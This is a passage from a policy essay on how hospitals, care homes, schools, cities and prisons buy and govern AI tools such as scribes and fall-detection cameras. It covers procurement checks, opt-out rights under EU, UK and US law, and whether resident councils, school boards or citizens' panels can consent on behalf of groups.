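Abridge's *Clinician Terms of Use Agreement* makes the individual clinician "solely responsible" for any consent needed to record patients. A doctor may therefore have to answer for whether patients agreed to be recorded by an AI scribe that the hospital chose.

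The resident is not a party to any of these agreements. She can still sue, because companies can't sign away her claims by agreeing among themselves who will pay, but she generally can't enforce their promises to each other. For example, if the vendor kept a transcript past its deletion date, the chain could claim breach of contract, but she probably couldn't.

### How hospitals test what they buy

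Hospitals have more staff to judge AI than care homes do, and most share the job. Among American hospitals, 66% said a committee or task force was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and 60% named division or department leaders (HIT Consultant, *71% of Hospitals Now Use Predictive AI, But a Digital Divide Remains*, 2025). More than half involved at least three parties (American Hospital Association, *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap*, 2025).

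They test less than those numbers suggest. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2024 survey of 2,174 hospitals. Among the 1,752 that used predictive models, 65.6% had tested most or all of them for accuracy on their own patients, 52.9% had tested them for bias, and 53.3% monitored them after installation. About a third did none of the three for most of their models. Hospitals reported on themselves, so the true figures may be lower. (HIT Consultant gives 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias, apparently because those figures include hospitals that tested only some of their models.)

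Local testing matters because a model can do well where its maker tested it and badly elsewhere. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a sepsis prediction model from Epic, the largest American vendor of hospital records software. Outside researchers found that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would assign the higher risk to the patient with sepsis about 63% of the time, far below its advertised performance. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Well-resourced hospitals are more likely to test than rural hospitals and those in deprived areas, so patients in poorer places may get less-tested software.

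Limited funding for AI governance is part of the problem. In a survey of 182 hospital leaders by the market-research firm Black Book, four in five said vendors' claims about AI were hard to verify without formal governance, but the median hospital planned to spend only 4.2% of its IT quality or safety budget on governing AI (summarised in Advisory Board, 2025).

### AI that skips the committee

Much hospital AI comes from a company the hospital already pays. In Everson and colleagues' survey, 78.2% of hospitals with predictive models got at least some of them from their records vendor. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed the next year's survey, which covered 2,203 hospitals. By then, 81% of hospitals used some form of AI, and 73% used AI scribes.

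Where hospitals got their generative AI depended on the task. Among hospitals that used it to draft messages to patients, 77% relied only on their records vendor, but among those with chatbots for patients, 83% relied only on other sources. Hospitals with Epic's records software were about 20 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than those with other systems, even after Richwine and colleagues accounted for differences such as size and finances. A hospital's choice of records software, perhaps made before AI scribes existed, may therefore influence whether its doctors record their patients today.

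Schools have the same problem, since a district that approved a word processor may end up giving its pupils a chatbot if the vendor later adds one. F3 Law's *Legal Considerations for AI in Education* (2026) advises districts to vet software again when a vendor adds AI to it, and to ask vendors to notify them of any change in terms that could involve AI.

Institutions can acquire free and cheap tools without any scrutiny. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities. Many cities let staff buy inexpensive software with a government card, without competitive bidding or a negotiated contract. In one city, departments such as the police and the public schools didn't have to consult IT specialists before buying technology. One employee had used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information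 to a vendor, which could then have used it to improve its models. A low price doesn't mean low risk, since a vendor may give a tool away to get the data.

Even when the cities made a full purchase, they had little information. They had to sign contracts for many systems before they could try them, and they seldom renegotiated later. Three of the employees regretted terms they had agreed to, because they discovered the harm only after the system was in use.

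Cities could ask vendors more questions before buying, and many now do. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, gives vendors a form with 23 questions. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (*Disclosure or Marketing?*, 2026) scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies. Sixteen vendors got top marks for explaining their product's purpose, but 22 got the lowest mark for describing their training data, and 21 gave no performance results. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test.

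The forms are voluntary, and the coalition publishes many of them, so vendors may reveal more in private. Kuehnert and colleagues think the forms work better for starting a conversation than as an evaluation. That seems right, but an agency still needs someone who can continue the conversation. A finance specialist in one small city told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming."

### Checks before and after signing

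NHS England has some of the clearest rules on what a buyer must settle first. Before a mental health trust buys a digital technology for its wards, NHS England requires it to:

- define what it will use the technology for, and on which type of ward;
- review the evidence for that type of ward;
- assess how the technology could affect different groups of patients, such as disabled people;
- involve people who have been psychiatric inpatients.

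The trust must also carry out a data-protection impact assessment where necessary, identifying the risks to people's personal data and reducing them to an acceptable level. If the evidence is limited, the trust should run an independently evaluated trial before a full rollout.

If the trust later wants to use the technology elsewhere, it must repeat the checks for the new setting. This rule would have been useful at the London trust that extended Oxevision from a seclusion suite to its inpatient wards. The rule's weakness is that the trust carries out most of the checks itself, and its managers may already want the product by then.

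The EU AI Act will require a fundamental-rights impact assessment for many high-risk systems. Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, will have to identify who a system is likely to affect, how it might harm them and what they will do if it does. This requirement and the act's rule on informing workers both start on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, welcomes the survival of these assessments in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026). But deployers may refer to their data-protection assessments instead of repeating the work, and EDRi worries that this could reduce the exercise to data protection.

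This requirement has two other gaps. Deployers only have to meet it before they first use a system, so a school could sign a three-year contract before assessing whether the software treats its pupils fairly. NHS England's timing is better, because a trust that finds a problem can still decide not to buy the system. The requirement also covers only listed uses in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement, which may not include a camera that detects falls.

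Buyers can also write protections into the contract. PGCPS, a school district in Maryland, forbids a vendor's generative AI from storing student data and requires approval from both the district and parents for any use beyond the stated educational purpose. The approval requirement is unusual, and it is valuable because it prevents the district from agreeing to reuse on its own.

*The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes contract terms for AI in public spaces that would suit other institutions too. The terms would ban unrelated commercial use of the data, give independent reviewers access to the system and set conditions for shutting it down. The proposal treats a public purchase as "a moment of democratic authorization", but whether it is one in practice depends on the city. Some of the seven American cities required the elected council to approve every contract, while others could buy without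 its approval.

### Should we rely on the buyer instead?

There is a good case that careful purchasing protects people better than asking for their consent. A care home chain with hundreds of beds can hire a lawyer to read eleven pages of terms and threaten to buy from someone else, while a resident can only refuse. A contract that bans training on residents' data protects every resident, including those who would have signed anything, while one resident's refusal protects only her. Large buyers sometimes win better terms. If a state education department has its own contract with SchoolAI, the terms of that contract, including its rules on sharing data, also cover schools that get the product through the department.

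Many buyers have much less power than this suggests. The care-home chain couldn't negotiate Nabla's terms through PointClickCare, which isn't authorised to change them. One of the seven cities struggled to reach a vendor, then found that its contract included only five support calls.

A more serious problem is that the buyer bargains for itself. Employees in the seven cities talked a great deal about price, and their technical reviews commonly covered security and compatibility with existing software. One described asking, "Will the vendor cover [the city] if we get sued for bias?" A city should ask that, but a yes protects its budget without making the software less biased. Similarly, if PointClickCare offered the care-home chain a discount in return for broader rights to train on residents' recordings, the discount would go to the chain, not the residents.

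A good contract can't replace residents' consent, but it can make the terms they are asked to accept more reasonable. The buyer should use its bargaining power to remove terms that no resident should have to accept, such as unlimited reuse of her voice. It should leave each resident the choices that depend on her values, such as whether to be recorded at all. It should also consult residents before it signs.

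Residents also need a way to enforce the terms the buyer negotiates for them. Contract law in England and the United States generally allows two parties to give a third person rights under their agreement. OpenAI already does this for its suppliers and distributors, naming them as "intended third party beneficiaries" of the clause that limits its liability to teachers. A care home could ask for a similar clause naming its residents. Then, if the vendor kept a woman's recording past its deletion date, she could enforce the promise to delete it herself.

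## Would a right to opt out protect people who depend on the institution?

Even if a resident could enforce a vendor's promises, she would still have to live with whatever system her care home had bought. A right to opt out would let her refuse it, but it would stay on until she did. Ethicists and legislators have proposed such rights for patients, pupils and employees, and some are already law. These rights work best for people who know about them and can use them safely, which often excludes the people who depend most on an institution.

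### Refusing an AI diagnosis

In 2020 the bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed that patients should have a right to refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning. A patient could insist that doctors alone diagnose her and plan her treatment, though the hospital could still use equipment that contains AI, as Ploug and Holm (2023) explain in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*. They gave three reasons for the right:

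- Doctors help patients form their own preferences and act on them.
- AI systems can be biased, and it can be hard to tell how they reach a result.
- Patients may have rational concerns about what AI in health care will do to society.

A patient could refuse an accurate AI system because she opposed a future in which software runs hospitals, which would make her refusal more like a vote than a choice of treatment. Ploug and Holm would protect such a refusal only if her concerns were rational and met the standards of public debate. To apply this test, a hospital would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. Respect for patients' autonomy is a simpler basis for the right to opt out, and hospitals already rely on it when a Jehovah's Witness refuses blood. Even then, the right would need limits where a refusal was very expensive or deprived other patients of care.

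By 2023 Ploug and Holm themselves had doubts about a right to refuse AI. A patient who refuses avoids a biased diagnosis but can't correct it, and she also loses any benefit from the AI. As the systems improve, more patients will give up the right to refuse in order to get that benefit. Ploug and Holm therefore proposed a right to a second opinion, which another, independent AI system could provide. But slides by Holm (2024), *AI threat to autonomy*, still list a right to "human only" care.

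A second opinion is a good remedy for a patient who thinks the software may be wrong about her scan, but it doesn't help a patient who doesn't want a company to have recordings of her voice, or a resident who doesn't want a camera over her bed.

Patients disagree about how much say they should have. In a study of stroke care, *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, many participants wanted patients or their proxies to have a say in data collection and medical decisions. One patient disagreed: "You don't ask the patient whether the doctor is allowed to use computers."

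Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, suggest asking what the patient wants to protect. She has a strong claim if she wants to keep her records from an outside company or make sure that a person decides her treatment. Her claim is weaker if she wants to control which thinking aids her doctor uses. This seems right, and it explains why a bedroom camera is an easier case than an AI-read scan.

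### What people can refuse now

Ploug and Holm's right to opt out is still mostly a proposal, though other rights are more established. EU law doesn't explicitly give patients a right to avoid automated medical decisions, according to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*. British patients can refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI, but it's less clear whether they can stop a hospital from using AI to analyse their tissue samples (*Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*).

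| Right | What it offers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data law | Protection from important decisions made solely by software | In force |
| UK data law | Human intervention after such a decision, and a chance to contest it | In force since February 2026 |
| California privacy rules | An opt-out from some automated decisions | Adopted, with compliance due by January 2027 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Human review after an adverse decision | Due to start in January 2027 |
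| Florida's classroom rule | No direct use of AI teaching tools until a parent opts in | Starts in 2027 |
| Oklahoma's SB 1734 | A parent's opt-out from classroom AI | Passed, with district policies due before the 2027–28 school year |

The British right comes from the UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025). Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the Act moved the law from banning most automated decisions to allowing them with safeguards. The right applies only if no person has a meaningful part in the decision. A fall camera alerts a nurse, who decides what to do, so the right gives a resident no way to turn the camera off. The rule is weaker still for law enforcement, where an authority can withhold the usual safeguards if it needs to, for example to protect public security, as long as a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably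 practicable. A prison might well rely on this exception.

EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a 2026 draft by EU member states left out a proposal to weaken the equivalent protection. European and British data laws also let people object to some uses of their data, but an organisation can continue if it shows compelling grounds, and a care home would probably cite safety.

The two American state laws on automated decisions have large gaps for people in institutions. According to DLA Piper (2026), Colorado offers review but no opt-out, while California lets a business offer a human appeal instead of an opt-out. California also exempts technology that a business uses exclusively to ensure physical safety, according to the National Law Review, and this exemption might cover a camera that detects falls. The California Privacy Protection Agency notes that the underlying law generally doesn't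 cover nonprofits or government agencies, so it doesn't apply to most public schools and prisons.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines human review well. The reviewer must look at the primary evidence, have the power to override the decision and not simply defer to the software. But a deployer has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and people can't sue if it doesn't, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. A lawsuit by xAI could also delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

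Parents have gained more direct control. State legislators introduced 134 bills on AI in education in 2026, according to MultiState. Florida legislators disagreed mainly about what should happen if a parent doesn't respond. One amendment would have required parents to opt in (Florida Senate, 2026, *Senator Amendment, Bill No. CS for SB 482*). A version that the Miami Herald describes let parents opt out and made public schools offer their children an alternative assignment without penalty. In September the State Board of Education chose opt-in for public and charter schools (Saunders, 2026, *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*).

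Oklahoma allows pupils to be opted out without academic penalty. According to FutureEd's *Legislative tracker 2026 state AI in education bills* (2026), the state also prohibits schools from using AI as the primary basis for grades, discipline or placement. That ban may protect pupils better than the opt-out does, because it covers children whose parents never read the school's letter about opting out.

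### When does a refusal count?

A right to refuse protects someone only if she knows about the system, can refuse easily, gets equal service if she does, faces no reprisal and can change her mind. Many schemes fail because people aren't informed, as when a hospital records emergency patients who don't know they can opt out.

Reprisal is a particular problem for opt-outs because refusing identifies the person who refuses. If five of 200 warehouse pickers refuse speed scoring, their manager knows who they are. A works council can object without revealing which workers object.

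The English NHS has for years run a large national data opt-out, which lets patients stop the health service from using their confidential information for research and planning. The opt-out does well on most of the conditions.

| Condition | How the NHS opt-out does |
|---|---|
| She knows | Badly, since many people have never heard of it |
| She can refuse easily | Well for most people, who can use an app, a website, the telephone, email or post |
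| She keeps an equal service | Well, because it concerns research and planning and not her own treatment |
| She suffers no reprisal | Probably well, since the staff treating her usually gain nothing if she agrees |
| She can change her mind | Well, at any time |

Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, a survey of 1,279 British adults in May 2026, found that 36% didn't know they could opt out and another 21% were unsure. 27% thought they had opted out, but the official rate at the end of that month was 5.62%. Even if everyone who had opted out was among the 27%, only about one in five of that group would be right. The comparison is rough because the survey covered the whole UK and some people may have been thinking of a separate opt-out at their GP surgery. Still, many people probably believe they have a protection they don't have.

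The national opt-out also doesn't cover every use of patient data. A petition asked for an opt-out from the Federated Data Platform, which the NHS uses to bring its data together. The government replied in February 2026 that the national opt-out doesn't apply to the platform, because its uses of data support direct care, are legally required or involve anonymised data (the reply appears on repetition.me). So the NHS can still use a patient's data in ways she dislikes after she opts out. The scheme covers only the reuse of data, so it wouldn't let her refuse a camera on a psychiatric ward.

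### One camera and four beds

Opting out is harder when people share a system. In the South Australian pilot, 41 of 57 residents or their guardians agreed to bedroom monitoring, or about 72%. Suppose that each resident of another home has the same 0.72 probability of agreeing, and that roommates decide independently. The probability that everyone in a room agrees is then:

- two beds: 0.72² ≈ 0.52
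- four beds: 0.72⁴ ≈ 0.27

If every resident has a veto, the home can use a shared camera in about half of its two-bed rooms and a quarter of its four-bed rooms. In a lounge that 20 residents use, the chance that all of them agree is about one in 700.

Majority rule would allow many more cameras, but only by overriding residents who refuse. At least three of the four residents would agree in about 69% of four-bed rooms. In 42% of all four-bed rooms, exactly one resident would refuse and be outvoted, so about three in five of the rooms that got a camera would contain someone who had refused it. In a two-bed room, a majority means both residents, so majority rule would not allow any more cameras there.

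Roommates may not decide independently, since they talk to each other and hear the same sales pitch. If roommates always agreed, 72% of rooms would accept the camera, however many people shared them. If they disagreed as often as possible, only 44% of two-bed rooms would accept it. The 72% comes from two unusual homes, so the exact percentages matter less than how quickly unanimous agreement becomes unlikely as rooms get larger.

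A home could put residents who want cameras in rooms together, and Minnesota's roommate rules already require it to offer a move if there is space. But moving a woman with dementia away from a familiar bed is a lot to put her through for a camera. A device that monitors only her, such as a sensor under her mattress, would often be better because her roommate would not have to consent to it.

Some systems can't offer an opt-out. A hospital can't easily remove one patient from software that forecasts how many beds it will need, and a prison can't let the prisoners it worries about most opt out of monitoring. In such cases the institution should say there is no opt-out and justify the system on other grounds. If an opt-out is missing only because the vendor hasn't built one, the institution should ask for it before signing the contract.

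### Who pays for a refusal?

Institutions object that opt-outs would force them to run two services. Temsah and colleagues distinguish a patient who wants the hospital to stop doing something to her from one who wants it to provide extra staff and equipment, and they think the second patient's claim is harder to justify. For example, a hospital shouldn't have to maintain a second records system for three patients.

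The cost of an alternative depends partly on what the institution has already done. A resident who refuses a camera is usually asking the home to keep checking on her at night. That costs little extra while the home still has its night staff, but much more once it has replaced them with cameras. Staff can also lose the skills that an alternative requires. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, one respondent worried that if AI reporting of scans became normal, nobody might be able to report them manually. Another said that without an equally available option, refusing is "not really a right that can be enacted". A home that offers an opt-out should therefore keep the alternative for as long as it uses the system.

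People who refuse may also get worse care. Temsah and colleagues warn that a doctor without AI may review a patient's information more slowly or less completely. If the software is better, the doctor should tell the patient so and let her decide, as with any treatment. She may have good reason to refuse, for example if nobody has tested the software on people like her.

A care home resident who refuses a camera that detects falls may lie on the floor longer after a fall. She can reasonably accept that risk. But if the home also cancels her night checks because she has no camera, it is punishing her for refusing. Equal service should mean that she keeps everything the home can provide without the camera, even if the camera would have made her safer.

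Researchers worry more about missing data. If some groups opt out more than others, studies and AI models may work less well for those groups. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare et al., 2024) examined how opt-out rates varied with age, sex and region, and what this could mean for research. The campaign group medConfidential (2026) replies that the national opt-out hasn't destroyed the dataset of England's cancer registry, though the people who ran the registry predicted it would.

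That is fair evidence against predictions of disaster, but it doesn't rule out damage to data about small groups. If 5% of all patients opt out but 30% of one community does, the overall dataset may look adequate while researchers learn too little about that community. Researchers could publish opt-out rates by group and ask people in the missing groups to take part. The objection also applies only to reusing data, so it isn't a reason for a care home to leave a camera on.

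### Defaults decide for people who say nothing

Suppose a school asks the parents of 25 pupils about an AI tutor. Fifteen agree, three refuse and seven never reply. If parents have to opt in, 15 pupils use the tutor, but if they have to opt out, 22 do. The parents' opinions are the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the default decides for the seven families that didn't reply.

Institutions and vendors gain from an opt-out because people tend to stay with the default. The NHS figures suggest that silence is a poor sign of agreement, since many of the patients whose data the NHS still uses seem to think they have opted out. In the same survey, 83% of those who said they had opted out used the NHS app, compared with 74% of all respondents. Opting out may be easier for people who already manage their health care online, which few residents with dementia do.

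An opt-in can also fail to protect people. Ploug and Holm cite research showing that people can start to consent out of habit, partly because they want something they can get only by agreeing. A daughter who signs twenty forms on the day her mother moves into a home may not notice that one of them is about a camera. The home should ask her about the camera on another day.

Monitoring in private rooms and reuse of recordings should be off by default. The home can easily knock on a resident's door and ask, but she may be unable to find or use the vendor's opt-out page. An opt-out is more reasonable for ordinary classroom software, where a mistake does less harm and a few lost forms could stop a lesson if consent were required first.

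### Opting out for someone who can't

If a resident lacks the capacity to decide, anyone with authority to consent to the camera should also be able to refuse it. Other people, such as a relative with no legal authority, could reasonably be allowed to pause the monitoring until someone with authority, or an independent advocate, decides. If a son wrongly agrees to a camera, strangers may watch his mother undress before the mistake is corrected, whereas if he wrongly pauses it, the home can go on checking her as it did before and turn the camera on later.

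If a son opts out on behalf of his mother in a care home, the opt-out should only be a pause, because he might be trying to hide that he mistreats her. The home shouldn't be able to opt her out of a camera that her family has installed, since the family may be worried about the home itself.

A proxy also needs a reason that belongs to the person she represents. Under Ploug and Holm's political argument, a patient may refuse AI because of the kind of society she wants. A daughter acting as her mother's proxy may hate AI companies, but she shouldn't refuse an AI-read scan for her mother as a protest, any more than she should cast her mother's vote. If her mother had always held those views, the daughter could follow them.

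People could also refuse in advance. Unless a patient changes her mind, the NHS keeps her opt-out on record even after she dies, according to NHS England's *National data opt-out*. When a resident moves in, a care home could similarly record that she never wants a camera in her bedroom. Staff would then know what she wanted if she later became unable to say.

Visible distress should count as opting out, at least provisionally. A woman who cries and points at the camera every night may be frightened of it even if she doesn't understand what it does. Unless she is in immediate danger, staff should turn the camera off before investigating. Her distress might instead come from pain, an infection or a new carer. Staff could take the camera down for a few nights, then put it back and see whether the distress returns. If it does, they should treat the distress as a refusal. As with Robert's tracking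 bracelet, someone from outside the home should take part in that decision.

A care home resident who has lost capacity can still object to a camera she sees, but staff can't tell from her behaviour whether she would want a company to train its software on the recordings. The home should not give the recordings to the vendor unless she agreed to that use while she still had capacity, or a proxy with clear authority has good reason to think she would have agreed.

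## Can elected or appointed representatives agree for a whole group?

A care home can remove a sensor from under one resident's mattress if she refuses it, but a camera in the lounge films everyone who sits there. If 20 residents use the lounge, they will almost never all agree to the camera. The home could ask a residents' council to decide for them, and the council could authorise the camera and set terms, such as where it points and how long the home keeps the clips. People disagree about whether the council's vote also binds a resident who refuses.

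### When does a vote bind the person who lost it?

The argument for binding her starts from the fact that the residents share the room:

1. The lounge either has a camera or doesn't, so somebody has to lose.
2. If every resident has a veto, one person can decide for the other nineteen.
3. A vote that counts everyone equally gives nobody that power.
4. So the loser has good reason to accept the result, as she does when the others choose the television channel.

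The argument against is that some decisions belong to the individual, not the group. Nineteen residents can't consent to an operation on the twentieth, however fairly they vote. She has a similar claim to decide whether a camera records her in her bedroom, because the bedroom is her home and a recording of her body is information about her. Losing a vote is also easier to accept if you can leave or expect to win the next one, but a resident who hates cameras may be outvoted for the rest of her life.

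A council's authority should depend largely on whether the home has to treat everyone alike. A council could reasonably authorise a lounge camera if devices that residents choose individually wouldn't work there, and if anyone who objects has somewhere equally pleasant to sit. It shouldn't be able to authorise cameras in other people's bedrooms. It also shouldn't be able to give the vendor clips for training, because the home can withhold any clip that shows someone who refused. For the same reason, it shouldn't be able to stop a resident from having a mattress sensor that affects nobody else.

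Bioethicists have debated a similar question about research, since a genetic study of a few people can affect everyone who shares their ancestry. *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research* (Weijer and Emanuel, 2000) proposed matching the protection to the community. Researchers would consult some communities and ask for their consent, only consult others, and add no protection for the rest. A tribe with its own government can consent, for example, but people who share only a diagnosis have nobody to consent for them. Care-home residents are somewhere in between. They share rooms and rules, but most live together only because the home had a vacancy. Consultation alone seems the right default for them, unless they have elected a council and given it authority over this kind of decision.

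*The value of communities and their consent* (2021) argues that asking a community's authorities for permission needn't conflict with its members' autonomy, because shared ways of deciding can be important to that autonomy. This is persuasive for a community that made decisions together before the researchers arrived, but it gives little support for relying on the consent of a council that a care home recently set up to discuss menus.

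The bioethicist Barbara Koenig describes consent as "consent to be governed". The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Your Body Belongs to Us for Experimentation* (2014) replies that "community wisdom" can become authoritarian in the wrong hands. Koenig's phrase suits decisions about a shared lounge quite well. But people can usually vote out those who govern them, whereas research subjects don't elect the ethics boards that Koenig would trust to authorise experiments.

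### From being told to being able to refuse

Representative bodies can have four levels of power. At the lowest, the deployer only has to inform them. At the second, it must consult them, and at the third, it must also give reasons for its response. At the highest, they can veto the system. A German works council comes close to having a veto, because the employer must negotiate with it or go to arbitration.

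A representative body's name is a poor guide to how much influence it has. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, on AI in health systems, distinguishes patients who help design a system from patients who help oversee it. It warns that patients' participation may be merely consultative unless their input has a defined route to the people who make decisions.

American nursing-home residents are at the third level. Under the federal rule in the eCFR, they have a right to organise a group, and the home must give it a private place to meet. Staff may attend only if the group invites them. The home must consider the group's views, act promptly on its grievances and recommendations about care and life in the home, and be able to show its response and its reasons, but it doesn't have to do what the group asks. Inspectors interview the resident council and ask whether the home has dealt with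 its grievances, according to AAPC's *Give Your Grievance Policy Another Look*, so a home that ignores a complaint about cameras takes some risk.

NHS England says a trust must work with psychiatric patients when it buys, tests, introduces and evaluates a digital technology. NHS England calls this co-production and defines it as an ongoing partnership with people who use services. The former patients who take part should have varied views and backgrounds, and a children's service should involve children. But the trust doesn't need their agreement, so in practice it only consults them. NSUN, the mental-health network, objects that trusts face no consequences for ignoring NHS England's principles, and that NHS England didn't state whether people with lived experience helped to write them.

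General hospitals might not involve patients in AI governance at all. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* reviewed published frameworks and found that they recommend including patients on AI governance committees. But the hospital in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* developed its governance framework with medical leaders, lawyers, cybersecurity teams and clinicians, a list that doesn't include patients.

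New York City's school board, the Panel for Educational Policy, votes on major contracts and can block them. Under its *Governance Bylaws*, the mayor appoints 13 of its 24 voting members, and the presidents of local parent councils elect five. Two high-school students also sit on the board but can't vote, according to NYC Public Schools' *Vacancy Election*.

Some prisons have prisoner councils, which can advise managers but can't overrule them. American prisons can restrict prisoners' efforts to form stronger groups. In *Jones v. North Carolina Prisoners' Labor Union* (1977), the US Supreme Court let a state ban a prisoners' union from holding meetings and stop prisoners from recruiting each other to join it.

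A good representative body needs more than power. The group should have chosen the body, which also needs enough information to judge the AI system and enough independence to oppose the deployer. People who disagree with the body's decision should be able to challenge it or vote the members out.

| Body | Power | Chosen by the group? | Informed? | Independent? | Accountable to dissenters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
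| Nursing-home resident group | Must be answered | Yes | Only if the home shares the contract and test results | Partly, since members depend on the home | Yes, to those who can attend |
| Nursing-home family group | Must be answered | By relatives, not residents | As above | More than residents are | Not to residents |
| NHS co-production group | Consulted | Usually not, since the trust recruits it | If the trust shares the evidence | Weakly | Rarely |
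| New York school board | Can veto | Five members, indirectly, by parents | It sees the contracts | Partly, since the mayor appoints most members | Votes are public, but most parents can't remove anyone directly |
| Prisoner council | Consulted | Sometimes | If the prison shares the evidence | No | Sometimes, through elections |

None of them passes every test. The school board has the most power but is only partly chosen by families. The resident group best represents the people affected but can't stop a purchase.

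### Do these bodies change what gets bought?

In New York, representatives at least sometimes decide for the whole group whether schools use AI. Officials withdrew a $1.9 million proposal for an AI reading tutor in December 2024, after the city's finance watchdog criticized it and some board members raised privacy concerns (Chalkbeat's *NYC withdraws $1.9 million proposal for AI reading tutor* (2024)). Haimson (2025), a privacy campaigner who had urged the board to vote no, reports in the blog post *Good news! AI contracts did not get approved last night* that three AI contracts failed to get approval in October 2025. One was for Amira, an AI product that, by Haimson's count, had by then been rejected by the board or withdrawn by officials three times. Another AI product, for children up to second grade, was defeated in April 2026, according to NYC Public School Parents' *Last night at the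 PEP, we defeated another AI product* (2026).

The board then refused a $1.65 million contract with the software company Oracle in August 2026. Nine members voted for it, six voted against and two abstained, but a contract needs 13 votes, so absences and abstentions help to defeat it. Officials had said that no AI tools were attached to the contract, but doubts about privacy and AI spending led to its defeat (Chalkbeat, *AI backlash hits NYC school IT systems*). About a month later, the board approved the contract by 16 votes to four (Zimmerman, 2026, *Oracle deal wins NYC school board approval — for now*). Officials had warned of disruption to help centres for more than 150,000 employees and to an enrolment service that takes about 1,000 calls a day.

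That reversal shows how weak a veto becomes once an institution depends on a system. The board would have had more freedom when the city first chose Oracle. The mayor's 13 appointees are exactly enough to pass a contract by themselves, but the current mayor lost the August vote just after choosing them. That loss counts against the view that the board is a rubber stamp, which many observers have long held, according to Zimmer (2026) in *Here’s the Queens civic leader just tapped by Zohran Mamdani*.

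Advisory bodies in the same school system have done worse. Haimson belonged to a working group that the schools chancellor appointed to help write rules for AI. When the group asked which AI products schools were using, an official refused to provide the list, citing non-disclosure agreements with the vendors.

The largest change came from people organising outside these bodies. According to *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026), the city's AI guidelines of March 2026 restricted nothing. Parents campaigned, a majority of the City Council endorsed a pause, and in September the city announced its one-year ban, which covers nearly 600,000 pupils. Amira was among more than 38 programs that the city discontinued or stripped of their AI features, so the earlier contract refusals had apparently not removed it from every school. Similarly, NSUN credits the English principles on ward technology to campaigning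 by patients, most of all by Stop Oxevision, which had no formal power over any trust.

### Citizens' panels on health AI

Citizens' panels are usually better informed than elected bodies, because the organisers give them time and access to experts, but their effects are harder to trace. Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the medicines and devices regulator, drew on a deliberation by 75 members of the public in March and April 2026. The participants met in three places in England and Wales and each attended three workshops, where they questioned real uses of AI and agreed on principles for regulating it. They wanted more scrutiny for riskier tools and continuous monitoring after approval. Commission members helped design the research and could watch the discussions.

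The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, according to *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). It would be difficult to show that the 75 participants changed the recommendations, because respondents to the commission's separate call for evidence also asked for risk-based classification and better monitoring.

A panel's agreement shouldn't be treated as everyone's, as a smaller panel on AI scribes shows. Newton's Tree, a healthcare AI firm, commissioned a dialogue with 41 people, who used an online platform and then met for a day. They said patients should be told about scribes and be able to opt out (Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* (2026)). But *Patients voice concern over GP AI transcription tools* reports that in a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in England, 81% wanted health professionals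 to ask for explicit consent. The 41 may have changed their minds as they learned more, or the two groups may have answered different questions. Either way, a hospital couldn't cite the panel as permission to record patients who want to be asked.

Standing panels can end up with narrow tasks. NHS England's *Health and Social Care Data Public Panel minutes and action notes* (2026) records a two-hour meeting in June 2026 attended by twelve public members. The agenda set aside 45 minutes to review communications about the Federated Data Platform, which the national opt-out doesn't cover. Such a review is useful for explaining the platform, but it doesn't amount to agreeing to the platform on patients' behalf.

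Panels seem most useful when they answer a specific question and individuals can still opt out. *Exploring Consent to Use Real-World Data in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy* describes a two-day citizens' jury of members of the public, carers and people with cancer, held in May 2022 to decide how one study should seek consent to use anonymised patient data. The jury chose an "informed opt-out", which set the default for everyone but let individual patients refuse. An Irish jury of 24 people had a much broader task and produced 25 recommendations on AI in health care, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). Those recommendations may help a legislature, but a hospital can't infer from them whether its patients accept a particular AI scribe.

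### The people who aren't at the meeting

Representatives tend to be the members who can attend meetings and argue well. Suppose 12 of a care home's 60 residents come to a council meeting and vote eight to four for a lounge camera. The home could truthfully announce a two-to-one majority, though only 13% of residents voted yes. Many of the 48 who didn't attend may have dementia and be among those the camera would film most.

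Separate meetings can help with this. The British commission also paid for online workshops with 26 people from groups that public consultations often miss: 11 young people, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. All three groups wanted plain information and a way to opt out. People with a learning disability also set firm limits on AI in high-stakes decisions, while carers worried that patients who couldn't use digital services would get worse care. In one large meeting, the most confident speakers might have drowned out both points.

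Relatives are often keener on cameras than residents are, but the federal nursing-home rule gives resident groups and family groups the same right to an answer from the home and doesn't specify which should prevail if they disagree. A home that wants cameras could cite whichever group supports them. Where the issue is residents' privacy, the residents' group should prevail. Families still need their own group because they may notice neglect that residents are afraid to report.

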